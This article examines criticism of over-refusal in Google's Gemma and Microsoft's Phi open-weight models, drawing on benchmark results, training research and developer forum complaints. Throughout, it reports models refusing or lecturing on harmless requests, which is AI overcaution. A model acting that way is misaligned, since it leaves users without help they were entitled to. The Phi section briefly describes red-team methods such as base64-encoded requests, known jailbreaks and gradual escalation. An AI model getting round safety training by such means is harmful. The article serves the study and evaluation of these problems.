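# Criticism of over-refusal in Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi open models

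## What over-refusal is and how it is measured

Gemma and Phi are families of open-weight language models from Google and Microsoft, which publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Since the first Gemma came out in early 2024, developers have complained that models in both families turn down harmless requests or attach a lecture to the answer. Researchers call the unnecessary refusals over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the guidelines of several large AI developers and counts a response as over-refusal when the model declines to help although a safe and plausible answer exists. In one of its examples, which comes from OpenAI, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could use the answer too, but OpenAI's guidelines treat that as misuse by the person, so the model should answer.

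### The models and the complaints

Each family contains many separate models, in sizes counted in billions of parameters (B). Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue a text. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests in conversation. Safety post-training is the part of this further training that teaches the model, among other things, what to refuse, so complaints about refusals mostly concern the instruction-tuned versions. The main releases came in this order:

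- February 2024: Gemma 1 (2B and 7B)
- April 2024: Phi-3 (mini 3.8B, small 7B, medium 14B)
- June 2024: Gemma 2 (9B and 27B, with a 2B model in July)
- August 2024: Phi-3.5 (mini and a larger "MoE" model)
- December 2024: Phi-4 (14B)
- February 2025: Phi-4-mini (3.8B)
- March 2025: Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B)

Because the weights are public, a dissatisfied user can also publish an uncensored version, a modified copy meant to refuse less.

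Developers discuss these models on Hugging Face, where most of them download the weights, on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, and on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Their posts are good evidence of what annoyed people. A typical example is a 2023 Hacker News thread about another company's model, titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process". But nobody can calculate a refusal rate from such threads, because people whose requests went through had no reason to post, and nobody counted those requests. When Cui and colleagues looked for refusals by sampling ordinary prompts at random, they found very few.

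Posts also tend to leave out the settings, which can matter more than the model. One such setting is the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Adding one that asked for safe as well as helpful answers raised the share of safe prompts that one version of GPT-3.5 refused in a difficult test by about 55 percentage points.

### How training produces refusals

Safety post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each prompt x with the answer they want, y, and adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log p(y | x), which makes the wanted answers more probable. For an unsafe prompt, the wanted answer is a refusal. For example, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) pairs a request for a guide to breaking into a house with an apology, a remark about the law, and an offer to help with something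 legal instead.

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. For Gemma 1, Google used human choices of this kind to train a reward function that gives each answer a score r (*Gemma*, 2024). Google used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Reinforcement learning then adjusted Gemma to produce answers with higher scores. For Phi-3, Microsoft used direct preference optimization, which learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward function. With either method, if the preferred answer to an unsafe prompt is a refusal, training makes the model more likely to refuse.

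Microsoft used safety data in both training stages and repeated the process in what *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls a "break-fix" cycle. After each round, a red team tried to make the model produce harmful output, and Microsoft used the findings in the next round of training.

Unsafe prompts share words and phrasing as well as intent, and a model can learn to refuse based on the wording. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary training instructions. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough to cut harmful answers substantially, but with 2,000, the model gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 safe questions that looked dangerous. They suspected that the training data had too few safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones for the model to learn the difference.

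In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of over-refusal by removing the harmful part of harmful training prompts and keeping the rest. For example, they took a request for help with a fake testimonial video and kept the references to making a video and endorsing a product, along with the phrase "can you help me". An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training also included ordinary harmless examples and gave them four times the weight of the harmful ones. The model refused looser paraphrases less often, down to 45.4%, as one would expect if it reacts to resemblance to the harmful prompts.

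Training on stock refusal phrases seems to make over-refusal worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained the same base models on the same unsafe prompts but varied the form of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the safe questions in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, when its training answers opened with a refusal phrase followed by an explanation, and 71% when they gave only the explanation. Removing the phrase left its compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

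Correct labels don't fully solve the problem either. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, included safe look-alikes in the training data, each with a helpful answer, and studied how training on the harmful prompts affected them. For a look-alike prompt x, define the refusal margin as

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

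A training step on harmful prompts changes m by roughly η⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harm⟩, where η is the step size and g_harm is the gradient (the direction of adjustment) from the harmful prompts. g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that would come from training the model to refuse x or to answer it helpfully. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harm was closer to g_refuse than to g_help, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts tends to raise m for the harmless prompt x as well. The gradients from the harmful prompts were also similar to each other, so their effects added up. The network's representations of the two kinds of prompt were visibly separate at layer 13 and overlapped more and more in deeper layers.

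Refusals can spread even to prompts that don't look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed one normal prompt through the safety training of a small Qwen model and found a refusal probability of about 10% in the early and middle phases.

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) compared the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues with a different training method, found the same trend in both, and concluded that refusal examples do not cause over-refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that stock apologies cause all over-refusal. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that training a model to avoid unsafe prompts by any method also makes it avoid similar safe ones, and that stock apologies add to the effect. Even Kim and Kim's explanation-only model failed to answer 29% of the safe questions properly.

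Most of the published figures come from small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with a few hundred or a few thousand safety examples, so these effects may differ in size in Gemma or Phi. The one direct link is that Microsoft used the question-to-instruction conversion of Bianchi and colleagues when preparing Phi-3's safety data.

### What counts as a refusal

People who complain about "censored" models conflate three kinds of reply. The first is a refusal on grounds of harm, where the model could answer but won't. The second is a capability disclaimer, where the model says it cannot do something, such as browse the web. The third is an answer that gives the user what they asked for but adds unwanted warnings.

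Refusals and disclaimers have different causes. Google's team found that training Gemma 1 on examples of hedging and refusal made it more factual, because the examples discouraged it from presenting false statements as fact. A refusal to guess may come from that training and have nothing to do with harm. A disclaimer that the model cannot browse the web may be true.

Automatic scoring can obscure these differences. The simplest method searches a reply for stock phrases, and the list that Cui and colleagues used includes "As an AI" and "It's important to note", either of which can begin a good answer. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer error. When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the phrase search counted the reply as a refusal.

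### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

XSTest is a small test set for which Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some questions contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("coke"), a figure of speech such as "killing time", or a fictional setting such as a video game. Others ask for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. They then made small edits to create 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe questions identify models that do perfectly on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

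The researchers sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A reply that objects to killing time at the airport, then suggests ways to pass it, is a partial refusal. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. Meta dropped the prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism.

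Röttger and colleagues acknowledge most of the test's limits. All the questions are short, in English and asked without earlier conversation, and some are ones that hardly anyone would ask. Passing a type of question is little evidence that a model handles it well, though failing it does show a weakness. Small changes in wording sometimes turned a refusal into an answer, which is also a reason to be careful with single screenshots on forums.

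OR-Bench uses language models to write its prompts, which allows a larger set than writing them by hand. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories. After duplicates were removed, it rewrote each prompt into five that should be harmless. Three other models acted as judges and voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they voted that it was unsafe, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the rewrite could still be included if the judges found the answer harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Replies to the full set are scored by phrase matching. GPT-4 scores replies to the hard and toxic sets, and counts a reply that only offers an alternative as a refusal.

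Language models both generated and judged the prompts, so some of the "safe" labels are debatable. Two experts who checked 1,319 hard prompts flagged 38, and on review the researchers considered about nine of these truly ambiguous. Yet one published example is a request for misleading claims about marginalised communities that the user should know about, and it is hard to call a cautious reply to that a plain error.

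### Reading the rates

Microsoft's Phi-3 report defines the two figures that matter:

- valid prompt refusal rate = safe prompts refused ÷ all safe prompts (lower is better)
- inappropriate prompt refusal rate = unsafe prompts refused ÷ all unsafe prompts (higher is better)

A hypothetical model that refuses 30 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 180 of its 200 unsafe ones has refusal rates of 12% and 90%. If it also partly refuses 15 other safe prompts and the scorer counts those, its rate on safe prompts rises to 45/250, or 18%. A second hypothetical model refuses 2 safe prompts and 16 unsafe ones, for rates of 0.8% and 8%. It does far better on the safe prompts, but it also answers 184 of the 200 unsafe ones.

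Real models that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more safe ones. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how often they refused safe prompts and by how often they refused toxic ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 releases of GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals of the hard safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, while the share of toxic prompts answered rose from 5.3% to 37.9%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, though. The April 2024 release of GPT-4-turbo also refused 12.7% of the hard safe prompts but answered only 3.5% of the toxic ones.

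Results on the hard subset need particular care, because a prompt got in only if at least three leading models had already refused it. Cui and colleagues themselves describe the resulting rates as amplified and recommend the full set as a guide to normal use. The gap is large:

| Model | Refused, full OR-Bench | Refused, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3-70b | 2.2% | 37.7% |
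| Mistral-large | 1.4% | 9.7% |

The two columns use different scoring methods, but on samples that both methods scored, the results differed by only a few points.

FalseReject, a newer test, selects its prompts in a similar way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, had one model write harmless prompts that look unsafe while another tried to see through them, and kept a prompt only if at least one of four further models refused it. Human annotators then checked the 1,100 or so test prompts. The main scoring has a middle category, "safe partial compliance", for replies that help while avoiding the risky part. Selection by refusal pushes these rates up too, as the comparison that Zhang and colleagues made across tests suggests:

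| Model | OR-Bench (sample) | XSTest | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 23.1% | 17.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% | 8.8% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.3% | 15.6% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 7.2% | 18.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B refuses almost none of the prompts in one test and about half in another. The choice of test can also change which of two models refuses less often. The larger Llama refuses almost twice as often as the smaller one on XSTest, but a third less often on FalseReject.

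## Gemma 1 to 3: reported refusals, test results and uncensored versions

Google announced Gemma 1 on 21 February 2024, during a backlash against its closed Gemini models. Nathan Lambert's newsletter post *Google ships it* (2024) covered both stories the next day, so Gemma may have had a sceptical audience from the start.

### The complaints about Gemma 1

The most detailed complaints are in two Hugging Face threads from 2024. One critic started the thread *Is it a joke?* on the 7B model's page and wrote that Gemma refused almost everything. If a prompt contained the word "site", the model replied that it had no real-time access. The critic also complained that it was bad at coding, repeated itself and seemed to ignore new messages, though it occasionally gave "great and detailed answers".

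In Horned's thread about the 2B model, *THE most unhelpful, heavily censored & biased model I ever experienced*, posters had the same trouble with "site" and "website", and found that questions involving dates or years triggered a similar reply. One commenter objected at length to the preaching, arguing that people naturally want to joke with a model and test its limits, and that if it must avoid a topic, it should at least do so with some humour.

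Google's developers seem to have replied in both threads. In the 2B thread, someone who appears to be Surya Bhupatiraju of the Gemma team asked for example prompts. The writer of the long comment replied but saw no need to share any, and asked whether the developer had tried talking to the model. In the 7B thread, a respondent offered to improve the model and asked whether the critic was using the chat template, the fixed format that marks where each message begins and ends. An instruction-tuned model is trained on conversations in this format and can behave oddly without it. The respondent added that the model worked for them even with the word "site".

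The critic had used a template from GitHub. It worked, but the model often answered earlier messages instead of the latest one, so the critic stopped sending the conversation history. The refusals continued with or without the history. After using the models more, especially the 2B version, the critic took back "some of the criticism" and suggested that less restricted models had shaped their expectations. They still thought Gemma suited only very safe tasks, not scary stories, jokes or Dungeons & Dragons.

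The examples in the two threads are of quite different kinds:

| Reported behaviour | Kind of problem |
|---|---|
| Mentions lack of web access when a prompt contains "site" | Capability disclaimer |
| Mentions lack of real-time access when asked about dates | Capability disclaimer |
| Refuses harmless questions after a "bad word" earlier in the chat | Probably a harm refusal |
| Won't write scary stories or play a fantasy game | Harm refusal, or failure to stay in a role |
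| Fails to respond properly to "hi" in one program | Malfunction |
| Alternates between yes and no when asked the same question | Malfunction |
| Asked for 2 + 8, replies that the context does not give "2 + 6" | Malfunction |

The disclaimers are real failures if the task didn't need the web, and they leave the user no better off than a refusal would. But they have little to do with censorship and may come from Gemma 1's training on examples of hedging. The arithmetic reply resembles a refusal because the model added that it could not answer, but developers would not train a model to treat addition as harmful.

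The evidence for refusals on grounds of harm is weaker than the tone of the threads suggests. Critics described these refusals in general terms, but most of the exact prompts that users posted show malfunctions. In the longest example, a user asked about a railway contract and told the model to answer "yes" if the text had no information on a certain item. The model answered "no" five times in a row.

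### Safety as a separate add-on

Critics in both threads wanted Google to put the safety training in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that users can load on top of a model or leave off. One asked why Google had to "destroy the base" when it could offer safety as a product.

Google also published the base models, as it states in *Gemma*, but these are not trained to follow requests. The critics wanted an instruction-tuned model without the safety training, which Google did not provide.

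Developers had the same argument when Gemma 3 came out. One, who wanted to translate and tag manga, thought a separate system should handle safety so that the model stayed intact. Others pointed out that Google cannot filter the output of a model running on someone else's computer, which leaves training as its main safeguard. Businesses may also want a restricted model, for example so that a customer support chatbot doesn't produce erotica unprompted.

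Google released a separate safety tool, ShieldGemma 2, with Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a 4B model that labels images as dangerous, sexually explicit or violent. Gemma 3 still had its own safety training.

### Google's approach and the reception of Gemma 2 and 3

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes Google's safety approach as reducing risks during training, evaluating the models, and giving developers a toolkit for building safe applications. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* mentions fine-tuning to align the model with the company's safety policies.

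In both technical reports, Google also predicts a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape", because larger and more powerful open models were already available. A critic could fairly ask what strict refusals achieve in that case, although the prediction doesn't show that safety training was unnecessary, since it was about models that had already gone through it.

Developers' reports on Gemma 2 were often favourable. One liked that it gave code without a preamble, and another, who had used the 9B model at home for months, praised how well it followed prompts. The 27B model also did well on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* that it soon ranked among the best open models there, ahead of some more than twice its size. They work at Google, but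 the rankings are based on public votes.

When Gemma 3 launched, complaints about censorship mostly concerned Google's policy against sexually explicit output rather than particular refusals. Some developers also complained that language models in general refuse to translate swearing or violence. But when a developer working on manga translation planned to test Gemma 3 on the violent series *Berserk*, another replied that models of this type handled it fine and only occasionally refused over copyright.

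### Gemma on OR-Bench

If forum posts were a good guide to refusal rates, Gemma 2 should have refused less than Gemma 1. Cui and colleagues found the opposite when they ran both on OR-Bench:

| Model | Safe prompts refused (hard subset) | Toxic prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 26.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0% | 3.0% |

Gemma 2 9B refused about three times as many of the hard safe prompts as Gemma 7B, but it also accepted far fewer toxic ones. The change was especially large for prompts about privacy. Gemma 7B accepted 25.4% of the toxic privacy prompts, its worst result in any category, and refused 14.6% of the safe ones. Gemma 2 9B accepted only 1.6% of the toxic privacy prompts but refused 87.4% of the safe ones, its highest refusal rate in any category. Whatever Google did to make the model refuse toxic privacy prompts seems to have made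 it refuse harmless ones too.

Google's closed models also became stricter. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of the hard safe prompts and accepted 21.3% of the toxic ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% and accepted 0.6%. Google says its safety processes for Gemma 2 are in line with those for its recent models, so the stricter behaviour was probably not specific to Gemma.

The hard subset may exaggerate the increase, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the models whose refusals determined which prompts it includes. If Gemma 2 tends to refuse the same prompts as Gemini 1.5 Pro, this selection would raise its measured refusal rate more than Gemma 7B's.

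Gemma 7B refused only 4.9% of the full set. Cui and colleagues give no full-set figure for Gemma 2, and its result on the hard subset is a poor basis for estimating one. Llama-3-8b refused 69.3% of the hard prompts but 6.8% of the full set, while the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57.4% of the hard prompts and 34.7% of the full set. Gemma 2's full-set rate could plausibly be close to either model's.

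### Refusals with persona prompts

A second study also found more refusals in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 1, using a very different test. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open-weight models three classification tasks:

- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither
- rating how polite a text is
- rating how offensive a text is

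The prompts asked how a particular kind of person would label the text. There were 15 such personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and nine ways of wording the request. The researchers sampled from the combinations, which gave them between 30,000 and 50,000 prompts per task. These are some of the refusal rates:

| Model | Sentence relations | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
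| Gemma 7B | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.07% | 0.72% | 2.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05% | 7.71% | 13.18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 2.02% | 3.80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56% | 35.69% | 87.36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.15% | 11.86% | 17.27% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Refusals fell almost to zero in the newer Llama and Qwen models but rose from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2. Gemma 2 still refused far less than Llama 2. Its 9B model refused more than its 27B model, as on OR-Bench.

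Gemma 2's refusals occurred under narrow conditions. The 9B model refused only about 0.03% of the offensiveness prompts without a persona, but 39.65% of those that included a persona and let it answer freely. Those refusals account for nearly all of its 13.18% average with a persona, so it must have refused almost none of the prompts that told it to reply with just a label. Across the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the Gemma 2 models refused 9.37% of prompts with a Black persona and 5.92% of those with a white one.

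Some of these refusals are easier to defend than a refusal to kill a Python process. A model that won't state what "a Black person" would find offensive may be avoiding a stereotype, although it should then do the same for every group. The scoring is also crude, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues matched phrases, including "no,", without checking the results by hand. They also counted replies that asked for more context as refusals. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they affected all the models, so they probably don't explain why Gemma moved in the opposite direction from Llama and Qwen.

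Neither study tested Gemma 3, and no published over-refusal rate for it has been found, so it is unclear whether the increase in Gemma 2 continued, stopped or reversed. Complaints continued with Gemma 4. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, a user objects that safety considerations appear in the model's visible reasoning even for harmless prompts. The user also found it more restrictive than Gemini, although Google states in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that both go through the same safety evaluations.

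### Why Gemma 1 drew harsh complaints despite lower rates

These tests don't cover much of what annoyed people about Gemma 1. OR-Bench would not show that a word as ordinary as "site" triggers a disclaimer. Because its prompts are single messages, it also could not detect the problem the 7B critic described, where one bad word early in a conversation led the model to refuse harmless questions later, until the user asked it to start over.

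Software problems added to the bad impression. OR-Bench tested hosted versions of the models, while the people in the threads ran Gemma on their own computers with various programs and templates. A user whose model can't respond to "hi" or keeps answering old questions has little patience left for its refusals.

Even a low refusal rate can be noticeable. Gemma 7B refused 4.9% of the full OR-Bench set, so someone who sends it 20 random prompts from that set has about a 63% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.951^20). Most people don't write such prompts constantly, but the critics were deliberately testing the model's limits and comparing it with other models. The three Mistral models in the study refused 1.4% to 2.6% of the full set, so a user who switched from one of them to Gemma 7B could expect two to three times as many refusals on such prompts.

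Gemma 2 was much better at ordinary tasks, where refusals are rare. Someone who used it for code or translation might never encounter the over-refusal that OR-Bench measures. This would explain why the 27B model did so well with voters on Chatbot Arena but so badly on OR-Bench's hard subset.

### Uncensored versions and the licence

Some dissatisfied users hoped others would remove the restrictions. In the 7B thread, one commenter recommended waiting for an uncensored version, but added that Google's Prohibited Use Policy ruled out removing restrictions. Another replied that terms of service had never stopped the open-source community.

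The programmer Simon Willison (2024) also criticised Gemma's terms of use. He noted on launch day that they allowed "responsible commercial usage" but required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. He disliked this requirement because one reason to run your own model is to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts, though he later added that such clauses were not uncommon. Gemma 4 came out under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, without what Willison called the "janky" additional terms of the earlier models.

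Uncensored versions didn't always work as advertised. By November 2024, sneedingface was complaining in the thread *The refusal rate is very high* that an uncensored Gemma 2 2B behaved much like the original and wouldn't even repeat the system prompt it had just been given. The user was disappointed because this was the first decent model that ran at a reasonable speed on a phone. Someone replied that they were surprised, since "even Gemma 2 is not terrible for refusals".

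The best figures on how many uncensored versions exist come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the firm 10a Labs (2026). The firm searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Most producers therefore seem to be occasional contributors, but at least one company commissioned an uncensored model for its own commercial service.

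10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. Among the Western entries with a known base model, the shares were:

- Meta's Llama: 52%
- Google's Gemma: 17%
- Mistral's models: 15%
- all other Western families: 16%

Gemma therefore makes up only about a tenth of the whole collection. These counts do not measure how much each family refuses. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese entries, even though the newer Qwen models refused almost nothing in the persona study. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, and the same may be true of Gemma.

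10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. It classified 411, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could have both legitimate and harmful uses. The figures cover uncensored models from all families, so they don't show how often people misuse Gemma. A single AI model sorted the applications, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

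## Phi-3 and Phi-4: reported refusals and comparison with other open models

Microsoft tested its Phi models for over-refusal and published the results, which makes complaints about Phi easier to check than those about Gemma. Microsoft also explained in some detail how it trained Phi-3 to refuse.

### The break-fix cycle

According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft repeated the same five stages several times:

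1. Collect safety data. Microsoft took public datasets, replaced some of the answers with new ones from GPT-4, and added datasets of its own.
2. Train the model. Microsoft mixed the safety data with its other post-training data.
3. Evaluate the results. Microsoft ran tests of safety and general quality to choose which versions to send to the red team.
4. Attack the model. The red team, which worked independently of the people doing the training, tried to get harmful output from the chosen versions.
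5. Identify weaknesses. Microsoft used the test results and the red team's findings to decide what new safety data it needed.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" simply asks for harmful content, in a single message or over a longer conversation in which GPT-4 plays the user. An "intermediate adversary" disguises the request in an encoding such as base64, adds a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training), or starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates.

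After several rounds of testing and further training, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. Because Microsoft designed the training data to address weaknesses the red team had found, the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar attacks.

The cycle was better suited to adding refusals than to removing them, because the red team was looking for harmful answers. Microsoft measured over-refusal with XSTest but mentions no training data made specifically to correct needless refusals.

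### Phi-3 on XSTest

Microsoft ran XSTest on the finished Phi-3 models and several others:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 23.2% | 75.0% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 26.4% | 96.5% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 12.4% | 79.0% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 4.0% |

Phi-2 and Mistral 7B refused almost no safe prompts, but only because they rarely refused any prompts, including harmful ones. Microsoft says it observed a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones across all the models.

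Llama 3 8B refused 6 of the 250 safe prompts and 163 of the 200 unsafe ones, while Phi-3-mini refused 58 safe prompts and 150 unsafe ones. Llama also did better than Phi-3-medium on both measures. Microsoft says Llama "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which is fair for the unsafe prompts, where the difference is five prompts. But Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many safe prompts as Llama did.

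Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium could have refused far fewer of the test's safe prompts without answering more of the unsafe ones. Phi-3-small and Gemma 7B are harder to judge because they refused about 96% of the unsafe prompts, and Llama 3 8B might also have refused more safe prompts if Meta had trained it to refuse that many unsafe ones.

Llama's advantage also depends on the test. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Llama 3 8B refused far more of the safe prompts than Gemma 7B, the reverse of their order on XSTest. Meta may have avoided the particular mistakes that XSTest measures without solving over-refusal in general.

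Microsoft did not publish XSTest results for Phi-3 from before its safety training, so the table doesn't show how much of the over-refusal came from the break-fix cycle. The near-zero figures for Phi-2 suggest that most of the over-refusal came from some part of Phi-3's post-training.

### Later small models

Phi-3.5 improved support for languages other than English. XSTest is only in English, so Microsoft tested refusals with XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language. A high refusal rate on these prompts is good, but it doesn't show how the model treats harmless ones. The red team noticed that the larger Phi-3.5-MoE often refused in English even when the harmful request was in another language.

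XSTest returned in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), with these results:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21.2% | 87.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.8% | 93.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 26.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 25.6% | 92.0% |

On XSTest's safe prompts, the results for Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini differ by one prompt out of 250. The improvement over Phi-3.5-mini that Microsoft reports is on a separate test of harmful content in several languages. Microsoft acknowledges that Phi-4-multimodal, which also accepts images and speech, errs "a little more on the safety side".

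From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the share of unsafe prompts refused rose from 75% to 87% to 93.5%, while refusals of safe prompts fell slightly. Microsoft made its small models stricter without adding to over-refusal, at least on this test, but it made little progress in reducing over-refusal. Llama-3.2-3B refused nearly as many unsafe prompts as Phi-4-mini but 13 fewer safe ones.

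For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft used machine translation to extend its safety training data to other languages. It tested the model for harmful output in those languages, but not for over-refusal.

### Complaints about Phi-3.5

In a post titled *Very safe model!*, the user SicariusSicariiStuff sarcastically congratulated Microsoft on Phi-3.5 and reported trouble asking it how to kill processes and about "other programming stuff". A Microsoft employee asked for the prompts, but nobody posted an example of this kind of refusal. The complaint is still plausible, because Phi-3.5-mini refused about a fifth of the safe prompts in XSTest, and Microsoft's own example of such a prompt is a question about killing a Python process.

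The best-documented example in the thread came from another user, ThiloteE, who told the model to be part of Team Blue and then to switch to Team Red. When asked which team it was on, the model chose Team Neutral. ThiloteE also found the Phi-3 models needlessly wordy and disliked that this one kept mentioning its name and Microsoft unprompted.

A Microsoft employee suggested trying the same prompts on the company's hosted version. There, the model replied that it was Phi, a language model from Microsoft, and did not belong to any team. A faulty local installation is therefore unlikely to explain the response, though it could explain some of the complaints about Gemma 1. ThiloteE eventually got the model to accept Team Red by dictating the exact sentence to reply with. Even then, it added a paragraph about how an AI does not belong to teams in the human sense.

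The model's replies are closer to a disclaimer about its capabilities, and a pointless one. Joining an imaginary team is harmless, and the model never suggested otherwise. ThiloteE blamed overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it repeats their patterns where they don't belong. ThiloteE suspected the examples of step-by-step reasoning, the safety data and the examples that taught the model its own name. Another user agreed, blaming too much synthetic data (text written by other models) and a "very forceful alignment".

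Third parties published uncensored versions of Phi models, but ThiloteE doubted that more fine-tuning would remove these habits without making the model worse. If ThiloteE is right, an uncensored version might answer the question about killing a process but still refuse to join Team Red.

### Rigid answers and thin knowledge in Phi-4

The main complaints about Phi-4 had even less to do with safety. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that most of the model's training data was synthetic. They argued that such data is easier to learn from because it presents reasoning in small steps and resembles the answers the model will later have to write.

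phil111, in *I Don't Understand This Model*, thought this had produced a model that was good at tests and little else. According to phil111, Phi-4 often returned the nearest ready-made answer instead of responding to the details of a prompt, and sometimes replied in JSON, a data format for programs, for no apparent reason. Another user complained that Phi-4 "refuses to follow simple requests", but went on to describe extra explanations and repeated answers. Someone searching the forums for refusals would find this post, although it doesn't describe one.

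Microsoft's own tests support part of the complaint. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Phi-4 scored 63.0 on it, against 78.7 for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Abdin and colleagues call this a "real weakness". They say their synthetic data did not emphasise strict instruction-following and that they expected more targeted data to help. Microsoft later trained Phi-4-mini on a large amount of such data, and it scored 70.1, up from 50.6 for Phi-3.5-mini.

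phil111 also objected to how little Phi-4 knew outside academic subjects. Phi-4 scored 84.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but only 3.0 on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The Phi-3 model of the same size had scored 77.9 and 7.6.

Abdin and colleagues reply that the SimpleQA score is misleading because they trained Phi-4 to decline when it doesn't know the answer. The score is calculated as

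F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of all questions answered correctly and P is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Suppose a model always guesses and is right 6% of the time. P and R are both 0.06, so its score is 6%. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong, and declines the other 94%. P rises to 0.5 and R falls to 0.03, which gives a score of about 5.7%. The model now makes up far fewer answers, but its score is lower.

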